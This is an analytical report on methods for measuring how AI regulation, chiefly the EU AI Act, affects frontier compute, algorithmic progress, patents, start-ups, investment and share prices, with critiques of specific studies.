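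*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) reported that the developers of most well-known commercial models didn't disclose their training compute. The EU's AI Office should have better information. According to Mondaq, providers must notify it within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP and keep records of how they estimated their compute to within 30%, which is much more precise than a factor of 3. But the notifications cover only models above that threshold, so the Office would also need figures from providers just below it. It would also have to check the figures. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, written for the Commission, discusses how hard it is to verify both declared and undeclared training runs.

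Even if official figures clearly clustered just below the legal threshold, that wouldn't prove that developers had trained smaller models. With a 30% margin of error, a provider that used 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations could estimate 9 × 10²⁴ without changing its training. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that technical ambiguities in counting compute create such loopholes. Comparing the reported figures with independent estimates based on chip numbers and training time would help to distinguish convenient estimates from smaller training runs, and only smaller runs could slow progress.

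The companies with an incentive to stay below 10²⁵ also don't set the frontier. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026), Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months and noted that the Commission hadn't committed to updating it. A leading lab would have to give up most of its training compute to get below a threshold set for 2023 technology. Bunching analysis could therefore show how the Act affects second-tier developers, but it would reveal little about the frontier.

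### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

A simpler approach is to track the training compute of leading models and look for a drop after a law takes effect, but this can be misleading. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the month the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 was probably the first GPT model to use less training compute than its immediate predecessor.

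Earlier GPT generations each used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch estimates that GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10²⁵. If GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, it fell more than 90% short of the trend. An interrupted time series compares a measure after an event with the continuation of its earlier trend. If a researcher used August 2025 as the treatment date, this method would attribute the entire shortfall to the AI Act.

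Epoch's explanation is technical and commercial, and doesn't involve regulation. In late 2024, researchers found much better ways to use compute in post-training, the stage in which a lab refines a model that has already learned to predict text. Labs had typically spent 100 times more on pretraining than on post-training. In Epoch's illustration, a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training using the old methods performs about as well as one with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training using the new methods. Applying the new methods to a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments, data and time, and OpenAI was under pressure to release soon because Anthropic's models were outperforming its own at coding.

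This account is partly inference, since OpenAI hasn't published the compute of either model. But avoiding the AI Act's stricter duties is a poor alternative explanation, because OpenAI would have had to keep training compute below 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a sixth of GPT-4.5's estimated compute.

The drop also depends on what the researcher counts. Epoch's comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so the total compute behind GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5. The count is also ambiguous when a lab uses a large model to write training data for a smaller one. Epoch asks whether the smaller model's total should include the larger model's compute, and there is no obvious answer. A lab that switched to this method could report a steep fall in training compute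 without using less compute overall.

Epoch expected the drop to be temporary and GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but Epoch's list of large models has no compute figure for it.

### From compute to capability

Suppose a researcher did establish that a law had reduced training compute. To find the effect on capability, they would also need to know how efficiently labs use that compute. A common simplification is

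effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency rises when researchers find ways to get the same capability from fewer operations. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. If training compute itself grows 4.5-fold a year, in line with Epoch's long-run estimate, effective compute grows 13.5-fold. The delay from a one-off cut in compute is then

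delay in months = 12 × ln(planned compute ÷ actual compute) ÷ ln(13.5)

A developer that cut a planned training run from 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to 9.9 × 10²⁴ to avoid the AI Act's threshold would lose 0.9 months of progress. A leading lab would lose too much progress for any plausible saving in compliance costs to justify the cut. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations to train, so staying below the threshold would have required a 46-fold cut and lost xAI almost 18 months of progress.

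A permanent freeze on training compute would slow progress to 42% of its earlier speed, measured on the log scale, if efficiency kept improving threefold a year. But this estimate depends heavily on which models the researcher counts. It assumes that compute had been growing 4.5-fold a year, which is the rate for the largest training runs, and those often didn't produce the best models. Epoch AI found that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 had used less than three times its compute, which is growth of at most 1.6-fold a year. With this lower rate, progress under a freeze would continue at 71% or more of its earlier speed.

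Developers can also raise capability without more training compute. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) lists data quality, architecture and later optimisation among the other influences. Cohere develops AI and has an interest in criticising thresholds, but this point is uncontroversial. *Beyond Training* cites four ways to get frontier capabilities from a model below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller pretrained model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, or using more compute when the model answers questions. None of the thresholds counts compute used to answer questions. A law could therefore lead labs to move compute from training to use, and a study of training compute would then record a large drop even if users noticed little loss of capability.

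### Algorithmic research under a compute cap

The freeze calculation assumes that efficiency would keep improving at the same rate, but researchers need compute to test new algorithms. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to estimate how much they need. He catalogued 36 innovations that Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek used to pretrain Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he found the paper that introduced it, added up the operations used to train all the models in its experiments, and recorded the combined speed of the hardware. He could then count how many innovations would have fitted under a given cap.

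About half of the 36 methods would have been possible under either of two very strict caps, one limiting total operations to the number used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and the other limiting hardware to eight Nvidia H100 chips. Nine of the 36 needed a negligible number of operations. Most of these nine are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so their inventors didn't have to train a whole model to check that the results were as good. Some still needed a lot of hardware. One method for spreading training across many chips used the equivalent of about 480 H100s, so the eight-chip cap would have prevented that work even though the cap on operations would have allowed it.

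Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and he expects the same of US export controls on chips. This conclusion is doubtful for the strictest caps, because a ten-year average hides how quickly experiments have grown. The next table applies a cap of 2 × 10²¹ operations, roughly the compute used to train GPT-2, to the figures in his catalogue.

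| Year of the innovation | Innovations | Within the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2021 | 15 | 13 |
| 2022–2023 | 13 | 8 |
| 2024 | 8 | 0 |

The cap would have allowed nearly all the early work and none of the work from 2024. Excluding the negligible cases, Barnett finds that the number of operations used to develop an innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). If that growth continues, the median innovation will take 10²⁴ operations in 2028. He acknowledges that caps near that level might slow algorithmic progress by then.

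Existing laws are far from limiting the compute used in the catalogue's experiments. The most demanding experiments took 3.85 × 10²³ operations, about a 26th of the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, and that threshold is not a cap.

Published papers leave out failed experiments and much of the later testing at larger scale, so each innovation took more compute than the catalogue shows, and a cap would have blocked more of them than the study estimates. But researchers under a cap would have run smaller experiments and abandoned unpromising ones sooner, which biases the estimate in the other direction. The catalogue can't show how much compute they could have saved, because the leading labs had plenty of it in those years.

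Barnett also gives every innovation the same weight. Developing the transformer, the architecture behind almost all current language models, took only 4 × 10¹⁹ operations and would easily have been allowed. DeepMind's Chinchilla study, which showed how to divide compute between larger models and more data, took about 10²³ and would have been blocked. Losing half the innovations could therefore mean losing much more or much less than half the progress. The catalogue also covers only pretraining, so it leaves out the post-training methods that, by Epoch's account, let OpenAI build a better model than GPT-4.5 with less training compute.

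## Patents and new firms before and after the AI Act

Outsiders can estimate the training compute of only a few dozen large models, too few for a convincing comparison between countries. Patent offices and start-up databases record the dates and locations of tens of thousands of AI inventions and companies, so researchers can compare the EU with other countries before and after the AI Act. But most patents and start-ups have little to do with the world's best models.

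The comparisons so far disagree.

| Outcome | Treatment date | Compared with | Estimate for the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI patents | 2021 | A weighted mix of four countries | Small rise, well within chance |
| New AI companies | April 2021 | United States | Significant fall |
| AI healthcare devices, patents and funding | Announcement of the Act | Earlier years | No sustained significant change in most of the data |
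| Business use of AI (France only) | 2024 | United Kingdom | Fall of 35 percentage points, not significant at the 5% level |

Some of this difference could be real, since a law might discourage new companies without affecting the patents of established ones. But much of it probably comes from how the studies were designed.

### Building a synthetic EU

Difference-in-differences requires a comparison country that would have changed in parallel with the regulated one, and no single country resembles the EU closely enough. Synthetic control instead compares the EU with a weighted mix of several countries. Economists have used this method to estimate the effect of California's tobacco control programme by comparing California with a mix of other states.

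The researcher starts with a donor pool, a list of places without the law, and gives each donor *j* a weight *w*(*j*). The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. A computer then looks for the weights that make the mix match the regulated place *R* as closely as possible before the law, by minimising

sum over the pre-law years of (*Y*(*R*,*t*) − Σ *w*(*j*) × *Y*(*j*,*t*))²

After the law, the researcher keeps the same weights and continues to calculate the mix. Its value estimates *Y*(0), the outcome without the law, and the gap between the real place and the synthetic one is the estimated effect. The table illustrates this with invented numbers of AI patents per million people.

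| Year | Donor A | Donor B | Donor C | Regulated country | Synthetic country | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 16 | 15 | +1 |
| 2 | 12 | 22 | 33 | 16 | 17 | −1 |
| 3 | 14 | 26 | 31 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 4 | 16 | 30 | 32 | 23 | 23 | 0 |
| 5 (after the law) | 20 | 34 | 33 | 25 | 27 | −2 |

The best weights are 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and zero for C. Before the law, the synthetic country differs from the real one by about 0.7 patents in a typical year (the root mean squared error, or RMSE, the usual measure of fit). The gap after the law is almost three times as large.

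The mix always lies between its lowest and highest donors, so if the regulated country is above all of them, no weights will fit. A close fit can also mislead, because with many donors and few years, the weights may reproduce random ups and downs that won't continue.

A placebo test estimates how large a gap chance alone could produce. The researcher pretends that each donor in turn passed the law, builds a synthetic version of that donor, and then ranks all the countries' gaps. If the regulated country has the most extreme gap, the p-value is 1 divided by the number of countries. With the four countries in the example, the lowest possible p-value is 0.25.

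### One year of AI patents

Tomić and Dragičević (2026) applied this method to three EU policies in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, a London School of Economics discussion paper. They used 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office (EPO), of which they class about 102,000 as core AI, meaning neural networks, knowledge systems and machine learning. Their donor pool had eleven members, including the United States, China, Japan and the UK.

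| Policy | Synthetic EU | Fit before (RMSE) | Gap after | Placebo rank | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR (2018), privacy patents | US 0.70, Japan 0.30 | 0.030 | −4.6 points | 3 of 12 | 0.250 |
| Green Deal (2019), green patents | US 1.00 | 0.122 | +12.4 points | 9 of 12 | 0.750 |
| AI Act (2021), core-AI patents | US 0.50, UK 0.22, South Korea 0.19, Switzerland 0.10 | 0.050 | +3.8 points | 7 of 12 | 0.583 |

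For the AI Act, the EU's share of core-AI patents was 3.8 percentage points above its synthetic counterpart's. The main text doesn't specify the denominator of this share. The ranks appear to run from the largest fall to the largest rise, so six of the eleven donors would be below the EU and five above it. A gap like this would be expected if the Act had had no effect.

One might also see this result if the Act had an effect. With 12 places to rank, the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 12, or 0.083, so the test couldn't have produced a significant result at the 5% level even if the EU had fallen further than every donor. Reaching that level would take at least 19 donors. The fit is also a problem. If the RMSE is on the same scale as the gap, the synthetic EU was off by 5 points in a typical year before the proposal, more than it was afterwards. The Green Deal row suggests that the scales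 do match, because its RMSE and gap are nearly equal and Tomić and Dragičević attribute that gap to an existing difference.

These findings use only one year of data, 2021, to measure what happened after the Commission's proposal. The proposal came in April, when almost a third of that year was over. Companies also often file first at a national office and apply to the EPO up to 12 months later, so some of the 2021 applications may describe inventions first filed before the proposal was published. The paper uses patents up to 2022 for the GDPR, and adding 2022 would have helped here as well.

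Tomić and Dragičević acknowledge that they can't make stronger claims from one year. In addition to using synthetic control, they compare growth rates. Core-AI patents in 2021 were 97.9% above their 2016–2020 average in the EU and 78.6% above it in the United States, a difference of 19.3 percentage points.

But this lead could have appeared without any change in 2021. If AI patents had grown by a steady 28% a year in the EU and 23% a year in the United States since 2016, their 2021 levels would have been 97% and 78% above the earlier averages, within a point of the real figures. The comparison therefore can't distinguish an effect of the proposal from a difference in growth that began five years earlier. The EU's lead also depends on the comparison group. In the rest of the world, AI patents grew by 102.3%, 4.4 points more than in the EU.

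The EU's lead over the United States grows slightly, to 21.8 points, when Tomić and Dragičević count only patents they classify as high-quality. The usual test of quality is whether a company sought protection in several major markets. They instead count patents with applicants from more than one country or inventors from at least three countries. This measure is doubtful for comparing Europe with the United States, because a team from Boston, Austin and Seattle would fail where an equally good team from Paris, Munich and Amsterdam would pass. EU research grants often require partners from several countries, so they could raise the EU's count without improving the inventions.

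### What the paper concludes

Tomić and Dragičević conclude that none of the three policies suppressed innovation and that the two that came with subsidies fostered it. For the AI Act, the patent data show only that AI patenting in Europe kept growing in the year the Act was proposed, and it might have grown faster without the proposal.

Two other parts of the paper seem to support the broad conclusion but add little about the AI Act. One is an estimate that regulation explains only 1.7% of the difference between EU and US spending on research and development (R&D) as a share of GDP. The estimate uses a general OECD index of product market rules to measure regulation, and its data end in 2023, the year before the Act entered into force.

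The other is the R&D trend. According to the paper, the gap between the EU and the United States widened gradually from 2005 to 2023, without speeding up when any of the policies arrived. But the widening doesn't look gradual in the paper's own figures. The gap was 0.82% of GDP in 2005, and averaged 0.80% in 2015–2017, 1.08% in 2018–2020 and 1.33% in 2021–2023. About half of the recent widening came before the Commission proposed the AI Act, so the Act is unlikely to be the main cause, but these numbers don't rule out an effect from EU regulation in general.

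Tomić and Dragičević argue that patents can't be misleading if R&D spending shows the same trend. Such agreement would be good evidence against errors in the patent data, but something unrelated to the law, such as the worldwide rise of machine learning, could have pushed up both patents and spending.

### Policy documents against the date of the law

The paper also tests whether patents follow the law itself or the policy signals that came before it. For each technology, Tomić and Dragičević counted official EU documents as they accumulated between 2005 and 2023. The 17 documents for AI include the EU's AI strategy of 2018, ethics guidelines of 2019 and a white paper of 2020. They then fitted a regression that in simplified form is

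log of EU patents = *a* + *b* × *Documents* + *c* × *Act* + trend + error

*Documents* is the running count, and *Act* switches from 0 to 1 at the treatment date.

The estimate for *b* is +0.467 and highly significant, while the estimate for *c* is −0.769 and not significant. According to the paper, this suggests that companies responded to the build-up of EU policy rather than to the Act. Such anticipation would make 2021 too late a date for measuring the Act's effect.

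A *b* of 0.467, converted from logarithms, means that each additional document is associated with 60% more AI patents. It is implausible that a white paper has so large an effect. EU institutions published more about AI as the technology improved, and companies filed more patents for the same reason. The regression contains only EU data, so it can't show whether patents grew just as fast in countries without the documents.

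The estimate for the Act is too uncertain to be useful. Taken literally, −0.769 means 54% fewer patents, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 84% fewer to 38% more. When the paper leaves out the documents variable, the coefficient becomes +2.054, which means nearly eight times as many patents. An estimate that changes this much when one variable is added mostly reflects the general growth of AI.

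Tomić and Dragičević also ran a placebo test that set the Act three years earlier than its real date, and they report that the results show anticipation. But an effect at a false date is also the standard warning sign that the trends weren't parallel. One could distinguish these explanations by repeating the test for countries where EU policy documents should matter less. If AI patents in South Korea also sped up around 2018, anticipation of EU law probably isn't the reason.

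### Subsidies that came with the Act

The EU funded digital technology while it was writing rules for it. Tomić and Dragičević list the €43 billion Chips Act, about €15.3 billion from the research programme Horizon Europe, and a separate programme for digital technology. If subsidies raised patenting while the AI Act lowered it, the total might not change, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the Act had no effect.

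The paper found that subsidies rise almost exactly in step with regulation, with a correlation above 0.95, so adding them to the regression made the estimates unstable. At a correlation of 0.95, the margin of error on each effect is about 3.2 times as wide as it would be if subsidies and regulation were unrelated. Tomić and Dragičević interpret their AI result as the effect of the whole package.

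Chips Act subsidies can't explain the 2021 patents because the EU didn't adopt the act until September 2023. The GDPR is a better case for isolating the effect of regulation because no comparable subsidies for privacy technology came with it. It is also the only one of the three with a negative gap, though ranking third among 12 is weak evidence of harm.

Subsidies might also reduce the number of patents at first. In *Innovation Policies and Inventors' Productivity*, Liu, Moshirian and colleagues studied AI inventors in 42 countries before and after governments adopted policies to support AI. They used a stacked difference-in-differences design, which builds a separate comparison for each adoption and then combines them. This avoids the common mistake of comparing countries that adopt a policy later with countries that already have it.

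Liu and colleagues find that after a country adopted a support policy, its inventors produced fewer patents than inventors in comparison countries, and other patents cited their work less often. But there was a rise in the number and share of novel patents, defined as those whose text has little in common with other AI patents of their time. Output recovered after about three years. Liu and colleagues argue that public money drew inventors into riskier projects that take longer. They show that novel patents are more likely than others to receive no citations, but also more likely to become breakthroughs.

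If that is right, subsidies could make the AI Act look worse than it is in the first years, and later they could make it look better than it is. They also affect the comparison countries. South Korea published a national AI strategy in 2019 and the UK published one in 2021, and together they make up about 40% of the synthetic EU.

Many European countries don't fit the pattern, because their patents became both fewer and less novel. Liu and colleagues suggest that Europe's preference for guidance and rules on trustworthy AI could have limited inventors' flexibility. Tomić and Dragičević conclude almost the opposite from European patents. Liu and colleagues' explanation is only a suggestion, because European countries differ from the other countries in many ways besides policy.

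### New AI companies

The clearest negative result is that the number of new AI start-ups in the EU fell significantly relative to the United States after the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The data come from Crunchbase, a commercial database of young companies and their funding, and cover over 55,000 AI start-ups from 2005 to 2023. The decline holds up under several checks, including comparisons with the rest of the world. The GDPR left only a slight and temporary dip in the same data, which is some evidence that the EU and the United States weren't already diverging much in 2018.

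April 2021 is a more sensible cutoff for start-ups than for frontier labs, because the original text already had rules for high-risk uses such as hiring software, and founders choosing a product could react to them immediately. Expected compliance costs and uncertainty about the final text are both plausible reasons to wait. The same result could also arise in several ways even if the law had no effect.

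Start-up databases often add a company only once it raises money or attracts press coverage, so their counts for recent years are incomplete. Suppose 1,000 AI companies start in the United States and 1,000 in the EU every year. The database now includes 900 from an older year in each region, but only 700 from the latest year in the United States and 600 in the EU, where companies raise money later. Difference-in-differences then gives (600 − 900) − (700 − 900) = −100, an apparent loss of 100 EU companies even though the number founded did not change. A researcher can avoid this error by counting, for every founding year, only the companies that entered the database within a fixed period of their founding, such as two years.

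Generative AI is another possible cause. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and the investment boom that followed was centred on the United States. Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, found that industries more exposed to generative AI later had 20% more start-up formation than less exposed ones. If, to use invented shares, the more exposed industries accounted for 60% of new companies in the United States and 40% in the EU, this effect alone would raise the American total by 12% and the European total by 8%. The gap for AI start-ups is probably larger than this 4-point difference, because Bena and colleagues also found that a growing share of the new companies sell AI products.

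Ending the data in October 2022 would remove this problem and still leave 18 months after the proposal. If the EU had already fallen behind by then, ChatGPT couldn't be the reason. But those months are also hard to interpret because investors put record sums into start-ups in 2021 and pulled back in 2022 as interest rates rose.

A triple difference deals with such general swings by using other software start-ups in each region as a further comparison:

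estimate = (EU AI − EU other software) − (US AI − US other software)

Each term is a change over time. If the number of new AI companies rises by 10% in the EU and by 40% in the United States, the simple comparison gives −30 percentage points. If the number of other new software companies falls by 20% in the EU and stays level in the United States, the triple difference is (10 + 20) − (40 − 0) = −10 points. A general slump in European software start-ups would then account for two-thirds of the apparent effect. This design would also cancel out delays in the database if they are the same for all software companies, but not a boom specific to American AI.

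None of these checks solves the problem of founders who move abroad. If a French team registers its company in Delaware, the comparison counts it twice, as it does other relocations. Looking up where the founders worked before would give a rough idea of how often this happens.

A relative decline in European AI start-ups after 2021 seems likely, and the AI Act plausibly contributed to it. How much of the decline the Act explains is much less certain.

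### Healthcare devices

In *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, Graham and Nur Akcan (2026) studied a single industry, healthcare, before and after the announcement of the AI Act. Over six years, they tracked approvals of medical devices that use AI, patent filings for AI healthcare products, and venture capital for smaller European companies in the field. Their sources included the US Food and Drug Administration and the World Intellectual Property Organization's patent database.

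The analysis found no sustained, statistically significant change, with one partial exception. In OECD data, probably the source of the venture capital figures, the averages for EU and non-EU countries differed. This difference would be evidence of an effect only if it grew after the announcement.

The lack of a significant change in approvals is evidence against a sudden collapse, but smaller losses could be hard to detect in six years of data. Suppose, using invented figures, that regulators approve an average of 20 devices a quarter, with a standard deviation of 8, and that the study covers 12 quarters on each side of the announcement. The minimum detectable effect, with the usual 80% chance of detection, is then about nine devices a quarter, or 46%. In this example, the study would usually miss the effect of a law that prevented 25% of approvals.

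The timing also makes an effect hard to detect. Medical devices take years to develop, so devices approved soon after the announcement were mostly well under way before it. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems hadn't started, so any effect had to come from companies anticipating them. The EU's new general rules for medical devices began to apply in May 2021, a month after the Commission proposed the Act, so if approvals had fallen, it would have been hard to say which law was responsible.

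### France against the United Kingdom

A master's thesis from Central European University shows how badly a comparison can go wrong with too few countries and years. In *AI in Business*, Ion (2025) asked whether the AI Act had reduced businesses' use of AI. He compared France, as the regulated country, with the UK, as the unregulated one, and 2024 was the only year after the law. Ion estimated that the Act lowered adoption in France by 35 percentage points (p = 0.089).

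Before the thesis adds its control variables, its estimate is positive, the opposite of the headline result. In the raw data, adoption rose in France and fell in the UK. The controls are three national scores for governance, innovation and digital capacity. The data cover two countries and at most five years, so the regression has to estimate seven numbers from at most ten combinations of country and year. Small changes in the three scores can therefore shift the estimated effect to almost any value.

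The other coefficients are similarly unstable. They imply that, with the controls held fixed, adoption fell by 62 points in both countries in 2024 and France started 92 points above the UK. But official British statistics that Ion cites put business use of AI at 15% in September 2024, about 5 points higher than a year earlier. The adoption data come from a file on Kaggle, a website where users share datasets, and apparently differ from the official figures even in the direction of change in the UK.

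The date is also poorly suited to measuring the Act's effect, because none of the Act's duties applied in 2024. Ion warns that the sample is small and the period short, and calls for later analysis. The 35-point figure shouldn't be used in debates about the Act, even as a rough estimate.

### Could patents rise while start-ups fall?

The patent and start-up results could both be right. A large company can spread the cost of a compliance department over many products, which a company with five employees can't do. If the AI Act deters mainly small newcomers, new companies would become scarcer while established ones kept filing patents. To test this, researchers could use the patent data to check whether patents from first-time applicants fell relative to those from experienced applicants, and whether this relative fall was larger in Europe than elsewhere.

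A simpler explanation for the different results is that the patent comparison ends in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, while the start-up comparison ends in 2023, after the American boom had begun. A fair test would use the same final year and comparison countries for both.

Patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after its first filing. An application that a company first filed in August 2024, when the AI Act entered into force, became public around February 2026, the date of the database release that Tomić and Dragičević use. Patent data therefore show little so far about the period since the Act became law, and even less about the general-purpose duties that began in August 2025.

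### How far patents and start-ups are from the frontier

Patent counts are a poor guide to who builds the best models. Liu and colleagues report that Japan filed nearly half of the world's AI patents in the 1990s and that China had a large majority by 2021–2022, while the American share shrank. After that, every top-ranked model came from an American company.

Three things help explain the mismatch. European patent law excludes mathematical methods and computer programs as such, so a better way to train a language model may not qualify unless it solves a technical problem. Patents also require publication, so a lab that wants to keep a training method secret may not apply for one. The counts in the London School of Economics paper go by the applicant's country, so an invention from an American company's Paris laboratory will often count as American.

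Start-ups are closer to the frontier in one respect, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral all began as small companies, but very few start-ups become frontier developers. If five of the 55,000 AI start-ups in Crunchbase did so, and every start-up had the same chance, losing 1,000 of them would mean 0.09 fewer frontier developers on average. In reality the chances are very unequal. A team that can raise hundreds of millions for its first model can afford lawyers. A compliance bill of a few hundred thousand euros would mostly stop start-ups that planned to build applications on other companies' models.

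Vinals Musquera and Brennen point out that researchers combine several indicators because no single one captures innovation. This works for studying European AI business, where patents, new companies and funding each cover something the others miss. But together they still don't measure frontier capability, because a law that delayed the next leading model by three months could leave all of them unchanged.

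## Investment, share prices and hiring

A company can cut its chip order within days of a new law, though the cut may take years to affect a released model. Funding rounds, share prices and job advertisements can also respond quickly, so researchers use these measures as early indicators of regulation's effects. These are only inputs, however. A start-up can raise less money and still build the same product, and a researcher who moves from Paris to San Francisco may continue the same work there.

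### Venture capital and the GDPR

The model for studying venture capital comes from research on the GDPR. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared start-up funding in 24 EU countries with funding in US states before and after May 25, 2018, when the GDPR became enforceable. They took 21,726 deals from Crunchbase and counted them by week, by country or state, and by type of company (healthcare and finance, or other technology). In simplified form, their regression is

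log of expected deals(*s*,*c*,*t*) = *a*(*s*) + *k*(*c*) + *g*(*t*) + *b* × *GDPR*(*s*,*t*) + economic controls

The terms *a*, *k* and *g* are fixed effects for the country or state, the type of company and the week. *GDPR* is 1 for EU countries after May 25 and 0 otherwise. The paper's main estimate of *b* is −0.194, which means the EU had exp(−0.194) = 0.824 times as many deals as it would have had without the law, a fall of 17.6%.

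Jia and colleagues also found that the amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%. Together, the two falls would mean total funding had halved, but one of their direct estimates of the total is a 26.5% fall. The deal-size regression uses logarithms, so a start-up that raises $1 million instead of $2 million counts as much as one that raises $100 million instead of $200 million. The number of deals is probably the safer measure.

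The data end only four months after the GDPR took effect, and most of those months were in summer. If European investors take longer holidays than Americans, EU deals will dip relative to US deals every August, and the estimated effect of the law could include part of that dip. The published version of the paper reduces this problem by using data from January 2014 to April 2019. It found that monthly deals fell by 26.1%, and by about 31% for start-ups that depend more on data, according to a summary by the journal's publisher, INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The larger fall for these start-ups is good evidence that the GDPR was responsible, because a general slump in European funding should have affected other start-ups just as much.

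The 2018 paper warned that investors might have moved money from European start-ups to American ones, in which case the comparison would count the move twice. The published version also compared the EU with the rest of the world excluding the United States and found similar results. Double counting therefore can't explain much of the estimate, although some of the lost European deals may still have taken place in America.

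*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that US investors led 20.6% fewer EU deals after the GDPR took effect. Deals by EU investors fell by 13.0%, which wasn't statistically significant. Joint deals between EU and US investors became about 37% more likely, mostly because Americans joined rounds that Europeans led. In a revised version of the paper, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) used a triple difference to compare more and less data-dependent industries in both regions. In the data-dependent European industries, rounds with American but no European investors fell by 19.2% relative to the others. This stricter design makes it less likely that a general loss of American interest in Europe explains the drop.

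Investors don't always respond early, though. The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016, and it became enforceable two years later. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, the published version of the 2018 paper, found much smaller effects in those two years than afterwards. Deals for consumer-facing companies had already fallen significantly by 2018, while deals for companies that sell to businesses had not. If investors treat the AI Act the same way, much of their response to its high-risk duties won't come until around December 2027. It is therefore unsurprising that the healthcare study found no sustained change in funding after the Act was announced.

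### Applying the design to AI funding

A triple difference for the AI Act could compare start-ups that sell high-risk products, such as hiring software, with AI start-ups that have few duties, in both the EU and the United States. This would remove much of the general AI boom from the estimate. But founders may not know which group they are in. FII Institute's *Politics is local but AI is everywhere* cites a study in which nearly a third of EU AI start-ups thought their systems were high-risk, although the European Commission expected only 5–15% of systems to qualify. Suppose 10% of start-ups are high-risk and know it, while another 23% wrongly believe they are. About a quarter of the comparison group would then act as if the duties applied to it, which would make the estimate about a quarter too small.

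Funding totals are also very noisy. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues, 2026) reports that mega-deals accounted for about 73% of the value of global AI investment. If that 73% came from ten equally large deals a year, ordinary variation in their number would give the total a standard deviation of about 23%. A researcher would have little chance of detecting a 10% effect in one year's total. Counting deals avoids this problem, but gives a frontier lab's billion-dollar round the same weight as a small startup's seed round.

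The country labels need checking too. In the OECD data that Bertamini and colleagues used, the table of investment by industry sorts deals by the investor's country, so money from a French fund counts as French even if it goes to a start-up in Texas. A study of the AI Act would usually need the start-up's location instead.

### Share prices

Financial economists use the term event study for a method that measures how a company's share price reacts to news. They first estimate how the share normally moves with the market, then calculate

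abnormal return = actual return − (*a* + *b* × market return)

Here *a* and *b* come from a period before the news. In this invented example, *a* is 0 and *b* is 1.2.

| Day | Market | Predicted | Actual | Abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | +0.5% | +0.6% | +0.4% | −0.2% |
| Announcement | +1.0% | +1.2% | −0.3% | −1.5% |
| After the announcement | −0.5% | −0.6% | −0.9% | −0.3% |

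The abnormal returns add up to −2%, although the share price fell by only about 0.8%. For a single company, this could easily be chance. If daily abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2%, the standard deviation of their three-day total is about 3.5%. Averaging over 100 independent companies would reduce that to 0.35%. But a law affects all the companies on the same date, and their shares tend to move together. Even a correlation of 0.1 between any two companies would raise the standard deviation of the average to about 1.1%.

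*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, used an event study to examine the April 2021 AI Act proposal. Companies that had both a deeper EU presence and faster AI hiring earned higher returns around the announcement. The pattern was stronger for high-risk AI and for companies with earlier compliance experience, and neither company size nor lobbying explained it. The paper concludes that investors valued experience with EU regulation, which it calls jurisdictional capital.

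This finding compares two groups of companies, so it doesn't show whether the proposal was good for companies on average. The gap would be the same if experienced companies lost 1% and others lost 3%, or if experienced companies gained 2% and others gained nothing. Investors may also have expected the Act to keep out competitors. This fits the finding that experienced companies came to earn a larger share of their revenue in the EU when their rivals had less presence there. Their higher returns could therefore reflect weaker competition, which might slow progress.

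Share prices respond only to the part of the news that investors didn't expect. Suppose California's veto of SB 1047 made a company worth 2% more than it would have been under the law, and investors had already put the chance of a veto at 70%. The veto would then raise the share price by only 0.6%. To recover the full 2%, a researcher would need to know the 70%, perhaps from a prediction market. The US debate on overriding state AI laws is even harder to study, because President Trump's order of December 2025 didn't repeal any of them, so any price reaction would have reflected a change in the odds of their being overridden. Negotiators reached the AI Act's provisional agreement late on a Friday night, after stock markets had closed, so Monday's prices also reflected a weekend of other news.

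Italy's ban on ChatGPT was more of a surprise. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that Italian companies more exposed to the technology underperformed less exposed ones by around 9% during the ban. This seems far too much for four weeks of lost productivity. If a company is worth 15 years of profits, losing all its profit for four weeks would reduce its value by only 0.5%. Investors may have feared a much longer ban, or the exposed companies' shares may have fallen for other reasons.

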